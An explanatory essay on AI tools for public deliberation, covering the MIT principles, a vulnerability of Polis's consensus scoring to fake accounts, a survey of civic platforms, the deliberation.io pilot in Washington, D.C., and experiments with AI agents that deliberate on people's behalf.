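Group-aware consensus lets a small group block a proposal, so fake participants can block one without persuading anyone if the software treats them as a group. In the earlier Polis example, a closure from ten o'clock scored 0.51 and an all-day closure scored 0.13. Suppose someone adds 20 fake accounts that support the all-day closure, reject the ten o'clock one, and vote differently enough on other statements that the software treats them as a third group. The formula then multiplies the ten o'clock closure's score by 1/22, which cuts it to about 0.02. It multiplies the all-day closure's score by 21/22, which leaves it at about 0.12, so the all-day closure now scores higher.

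This is a strong argument for the anonymous identity checks that Tsai proposed. Elections with paper ballots work similarly, since an official checks a voter's name and then hands over an unmarked ballot. An online version could use a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets the city sign a resident's random code without seeing it. The platform can later recognise the signature and accept each code once, but neither the platform nor the city can connect the code to the resident's name. A platform can also verify identities and let people post under pseudonyms, as deliberation.io does, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Whoever holds the list of names then has to protect it.

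Anonymity would let a shopkeeper criticise the council without fear of losing her licence, though in a small town her neighbours might recognise her from her delivery times. Verification protects equality by limiting each person to one account, but a verified resident can still paste in a chatbot's text or sell her code. Requiring official documents may also exclude residents who lack them.

### Is the main obstacle institutional?

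Someone has to demand all of these safeguards and check that they work. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that public institutions mostly can't do this because they lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks. "This is not a problem with a technical solution," Weinberg writes. The article describes a pattern in which an institution with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and a vendor interprets it generously. The contract contains accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and the institution either waives its right to audit the software or exercises that right badly.

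Weinberg doesn't name particular contracts, but Östling and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked platforms whether outsiders could audit and understand their AI. Four said they had mechanisms for this, but LiquidFeedback shared no policy document and Go Vocal gave no information about its source code. A town clerk would probably learn no more than the researchers did. Go Vocal also admitted that its current methods probably don't make the process more accountable, and may make it less so when AI merges several people's views into a new text.

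*The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) objects that people keep believing better technology can fundamentally change democracy, even though earlier technologies disappointed them. They once expected the "Information Superhighway" to transform democracy, and by the 2010s they expected the same of open data and civic technology, meaning digital tools for public participation. The paper quotes the sociologist Armand Mattelart, who saw in such enthusiasm a "strange alchemy of cynicism, naïveté, and amnesia", and it counts supporters of deliberative democracy among those most captivated by technology.

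Tsai and colleagues could accept much of both works, neither of which is a reply to them. They wrote their framework for policymakers as well as technologists, and a council could turn the four principles into questions for a vendor. They could add that capable institutions still need technical research. Even a well-staffed council would have no reason to look for the gap that Zhu and colleagues measured unless someone had told it such gaps exist. Weinberg's own remedies include a technical test that disqualifies a summary tool from public use unless it protects rare and dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do. The four principles are less useful to a buyer here because they set no pass mark. Weinberg also wants platforms to show participants how the software classified their comments, so they can report mistakes.

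The historical objection is harder to answer. Tsai and colleagues could cite the randomised trials of the Stanford platform and the Habermas Machine experiment as evidence that some of these tools work. But those studies measured what happened to participants, while past disappointments were largely about what governments did afterwards. Östling and colleagues looked for convincing evidence that AI had affected the results of deliberation and found none. They concluded that the platforms do not fundamentally challenge existing power relations.

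## How was the paper received, and what was built on it?

At least one group of outside researchers has built a study directly on the MIT paper. The paper's authors have returned to it in at least three later works: an essay, a description of a platform they built, and a conference paper. A city government has since used the platform.

### An outside survey of the 27 platforms

Östling and colleagues took the paper's list of 27 platforms as their sample. They read the platforms' websites and the academic literature, then emailed the organisations a short survey. They asked whether AI made deliberation more legitimate rather than applying the paper's four principles, though they borrowed its idea of agency when they discussed risks. They considered *input* legitimacy, which concerns whether everyone affected can take part on equal terms, and *throughput* legitimacy, which concerns whether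 the process is open, accountable and balanced. They left out *output* legitimacy, which concerns whether the resulting policies work, partly because it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the politics around it.

Östling and colleagues had assumed that all twelve platforms that replied used AI, but only six did. This is weak evidence of how common AI was across the list, because another 15 platforms did not reply. The share could be anywhere from 22%, if none of those 15 used AI, to 78%, if all of them did. The real minimum is slightly higher, because Assembl has an AI chatbot and was not among the six.

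Only four platforms answered each question about whether AI had improved their deliberations:

| "Using AI makes the deliberation more..." | Strongly agreed | Neutral | Tended to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| inclusive | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| balanced | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| transparent and accountable | 0 | 3 | 1 |

One platform that strongly agreed about inclusion was still only planning the relevant features. None of the platforms gave evidence for its answer, although the survey asked for it.

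A survey this small can show that a practice exists, or that a few vendors had no proof to offer when asked, but not how well AI works. With only four answers, one different answer would change a result by 25 percentage points. The row on transparency is still informative, because these organisations run the software and have a reason to praise it, yet none of them said AI had made their process more transparent.

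No platform reported using AI to check facts. None of the four principles mentions accuracy, so they would not obviously have prompted a platform to do so. Yet residents would struggle to form their own opinion of a street closure if the traffic figures were invented. The company Delib had kept AI out of its platform Dialogue altogether. It told Östling and colleagues that it first wanted to be certain AI would help public decisions and not distort them.

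### From a framework to a platform

Tsai and Pentland referred back to the framework in their 2024 chapter for The Digitalist Papers, then asked whether anyone would want to take part, a problem the four principles do not cover. They argue that designers have to make people want to talk to one another and then to understand one another. In an old town square, someone who found the argument too heated could step back to the edge and keep listening, but online, people are either in the middle of the shouting or absent. Tsai and Pentland also want connections between towns, because they are wary of relying only on local politics to reduce polarisation. Many American towns lean so heavily towards one party that local discussion could harden the national divide.

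The team's own platform, deliberation.io, lets people keep some distance, since participants answer questions alone and see other people's views as charts and comments. Work on it began in August 2024, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). *DELIBERATION.IO*, by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, gives the fullest description of the platform, and five of its seven authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The code is open source, so a town can inspect it, change it and run its own copy.

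An organiser builds a deliberation by dragging modules onto a series of pages. Four of the seven modules are ordinary survey tools: a text box, a rating scale, a multiple-choice question and a panel for background information. *Comment Voting* lets participants post comments and vote on each other's. *Face of the Crowd* shows how everyone's ratings are distributed. *AI Socratic Dialogue*, the only one of the seven built around generative AI, asks participants a series of questions about their opinions.

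One module can use the responses collected in another. In an example from Pei and colleagues, participants rate a policy on a five-point scale, then explain their position on a page that shows the distribution of everyone's ratings. On the high street, this would record the shopkeeper's rating before her neighbours could sway it. But she would see the chart while writing her reasons, and she could go back and change her answers. A council worried about early consensus would do better to ask for the reasons first. The software allows either order, so participants' agency depends partly on the organiser.

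Pei and colleagues list five design principles: open science, transparency, flexibility, human agency and accessibility. They overlap only partly with the 2024 framework:

| 2024 principle | Closest principle of deliberation.io | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and autonomy | Human agency | Little, on paper |
| Mutual respect | None | A stated aim, though the team has measured respect in an experiment |
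| Fairness, equality and inclusion | Accessibility | Equal influence and protection for minority views |
| Active citizenship | Human agency, in part | Whether people get better at deliberating |

Transparency was a background assumption in 2024 and is now a separate principle. Open science and flexibility mainly serve researchers and organisers. Accessibility covers plain language and different devices, but support for several languages was still only planned, which is a gap for a platform meant to include everyone.

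The team tested several modules in its own experiments. Pei and colleagues call the effects of the Socratic chatbot "substantial" but do not say how many people took part. MIT GOV/LAB was more cautious in a later digest, calling the results preliminary and saying only that AI-assisted reasoning "may" make opinions more moderate.

### Washington, D.C., and Ghana

The team's work in Washington began in March 2025, when it ran online and in-person discussions about AI in education, according to The Stanford Daily. The city's Office of the Chief Technology Officer (OCTO) then chose deliberation.io for a 15 July public meeting about AI in city services. OCTO's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025) described Washington as the first American city to use the platform and included a promise to share a report at the end of the pilot.

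More than 100 residents took part, according to OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025). That figure covers both the discussion groups in the building and the online dialogue, so readers cannot tell from it how many people used the software. The groups had half an hour, and the DC government's agenda listed a single question for them, which asked how they would like AI to improve their access to city services in a particular role, such as renter or parent. Because the question presupposed that residents wanted AI, anyone who would rather have a person answer the phone had to start by disputing that premise.

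Residents mostly asked for simpler services. Homeowners wanted one page with the taxes, permits and maintenance records for their property. Parents and carers wanted a language model that had information on the city's services and could help them register. Renters wanted a single chatbot for rights, benefits and requests. Every group wanted one place to start, whichever agency was responsible. Residents also wanted to know that their data would be secure.

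OCTO committed to publishing a summary, using the answers to guide its spending on AI and websites, and continuing to use deliberation.io. It also reported that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in modernising the city's web portals. That wording suggests that the city had already chosen the investment and welcomed residents' agreement. The investment may well be worthwhile, but OCTO's account does not identify a decision that residents changed.

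About four months into the pilot, participants were answering a broader question about how much the city government should be involved in supporting AI innovation. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* treats this as the central question since July, but OCTO introduced it as new in November. Chen told StateScoop that most users were D.C. residents and employees spread across all eight wards, with some people from Maryland and Virginia. The article doesn't give the total number of users.

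The platform did not check whether participants lived in Washington. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, defended this by saying that the city also wanted to hear from commuters. That is reasonable for a discussion about websites but riskier for one about local budgets, a topic Miller was considering next. Enríquez and colleagues later described deliberation.io as requiring identity verification. But the system Pei and colleagues describe uses a public link and gives each participant an anonymous token, which would not by itself stop one person from collecting several.

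Miller preferred an academic partner to a commercial one because the public could scrutinise its work. In the same interview, he said that only the city's team and the university team had access to the data. OCTO's report was due at the end of the pilot, but the city had set no end date for testing when StateScoop spoke to Miller. Neither the report nor any independent evaluation appears to have been published, although Enríquez and colleagues themselves call on platform developers to submit to independent evaluation.

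Less is documented about Ghana. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab mentions partners there, and *Translational Research and Perspectives* lists the country as an active deployment. The lab lists topics for Ghana and the United States together, including human rights and governance reforms, but gives no participant numbers or results. Ghana's National Commission for Civic Education describes a visit by researchers who hoped to use Deliberation.io to help citizens understand proposed constitutional changes. It credits the system to a University of Pennsylvania team, so this may be a separate project. Explaining the proposals would also fall short of deliberation, which requires citizens to discuss and respond to them.

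### The principles two years later

In 2026 Enríquez, Pei and Pentland published a position paper without Tsai. It argues for a view rather than reporting a new experiment. The International Conference on Machine Learning selected it as a spotlight paper, a distinction for the top 5% of submissions.

Enríquez and colleagues kept the four principles almost unchanged, and the most interesting difference is in active citizenship. Under the 2024 wording, AI should augment citizens' capacities rather than *diminish* them. Under the new wording, it should augment citizenship rather than *substitute* for it. A tool could meet one standard and fail the other. Translation software substitutes for a skill without making anyone a worse citizen, while a flattering chatbot could weaken people's judgment without doing any of their work for them. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep language models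 away from formal decisions and use them in the informal discussion beforehand. This is a more limited role than the original proposal's title, "Direct Democracy and Generative AI", suggests.

They call the four principles "both necessary and sufficient" for pro-democratic AI, and defend them against more familiar alternatives. A manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation. Accountability helps enforce a standard, but someone still has to choose the standard. Safety rules out harm, but a safe system may do nothing to strengthen democracy. Efficiency can do damage because people need time to understand each other and change their minds, so AI should make information easier to get without rushing people's thinking. User satisfaction is a poor guide, since people may prefer agreement to a useful challenge.

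These arguments show that none of the alternatives is enough on its own, but not that the four principles are enough. If a vendor keeps its software secret, the council cannot tell whether it respects anyone's agency, so transparency is necessary in practice even if it is not the ultimate goal. The position on efficiency is more defensible than it first looks, because Enríquez and colleagues want to save money on reading and sorting while leaving the slow part to the participants. They accept that well-designed platforms can support good discussion at a modest scale without AI, and their case for adding it rests heavily on cost, since summarising another thousand comments takes computing power instead of another team of facilitators.

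They prefer AI that discovers consensus to AI that generates it because of the same concern. When software finds a comment that both sides already support without knowing they agree, nobody has to change position.

Discovering agreement is difficult to separate from generating it. Enríquez and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine as evidence that AI can identify areas of agreement, although that system drafts every statement it offers. Pei, their colleague on deliberation.io and a co-author of the position paper, told The Stanford Daily about tests of an AI moderator that "generates the consensus statement" and the questions for the next round. Pei said the final petitions were overwhelmingly positive and took this as a sign that AI can improve the results of large discussions.

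Suppose one resident writes that closing the street at ten o'clock is fine if the vans can get in first, and another wants it closed once deliveries are done. Software that promotes either comment discovers consensus, while software that writes "close the street after the morning deliveries" generates it. The generated sentence may still represent both residents better than either comment does. Whether the residents can reject or rewrite that sentence probably matters more than who wrote it.

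### Letting someone else deliberate

Enríquez and colleagues also reject liquid democracy, in which a citizen can pass her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on again. They cite experiments in which delegation did worse than both universal majority voting and letting people abstain. Ethelo, a platform on the MIT list, has been developing a feature that lets users divide their trust among several delegates. Östling and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach. They think it could include people who have little time or expertise, but that it would work only if people chose their delegates thoughtfully.

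Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tested a more radical form of delegation, in which AI joins a public discussion in a person's place (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). An agent interviews someone about her views, then argues for them in a meeting with other agents. This is close to the button, described earlier, that would write a resident's comments and cast her votes. Their paper, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cites the Washington pilot as an example of AI supporting public discussion.

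In their experiment, 746 people helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

Participants changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them. This supports the worry behind active citizenship that people who send an agent miss part of what deliberation is supposed to do for them. The comparison probably understates the loss, because even those who joined directly were talking to AI agents rather than other people. Agents could also make deliberation less equal. In a separate simulation of almost 6,000 deliberations, agents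 had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A resident who learned this could gain an advantage over neighbours who had asked their agents to be polite. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

### Tsai's later remark

Tsai told a forum at MIT, in Daniel's paraphrase, that AI in many ways runs against the norms and commitments a healthy democracy needs. She also said there were "absolutely examples" of AI having a positive effect on democracy, and that this depended on "designing with the right principles and evaluating them rigorously". These quoted words suggest she had not given up on the 2024 project. The 2024 framework depends on a similar view, because a technology that was democratic by default would not need democratic principles to guide it.

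Her example, the Socratic chatbot and its moderating effect, was a slightly awkward choice. Enríquez and colleagues say that AI must not pressure people to reach particular conclusions, and a chatbot that reliably moves people towards the middle comes close to doing so, even if it only asks questions. Its users felt no less in control, but a moderate position is not always the right one. A wheelchair user who insists on parking near the pharmacy has a good reason not to compromise, and a chatbot that softened her position could leave the council with a worse plan.
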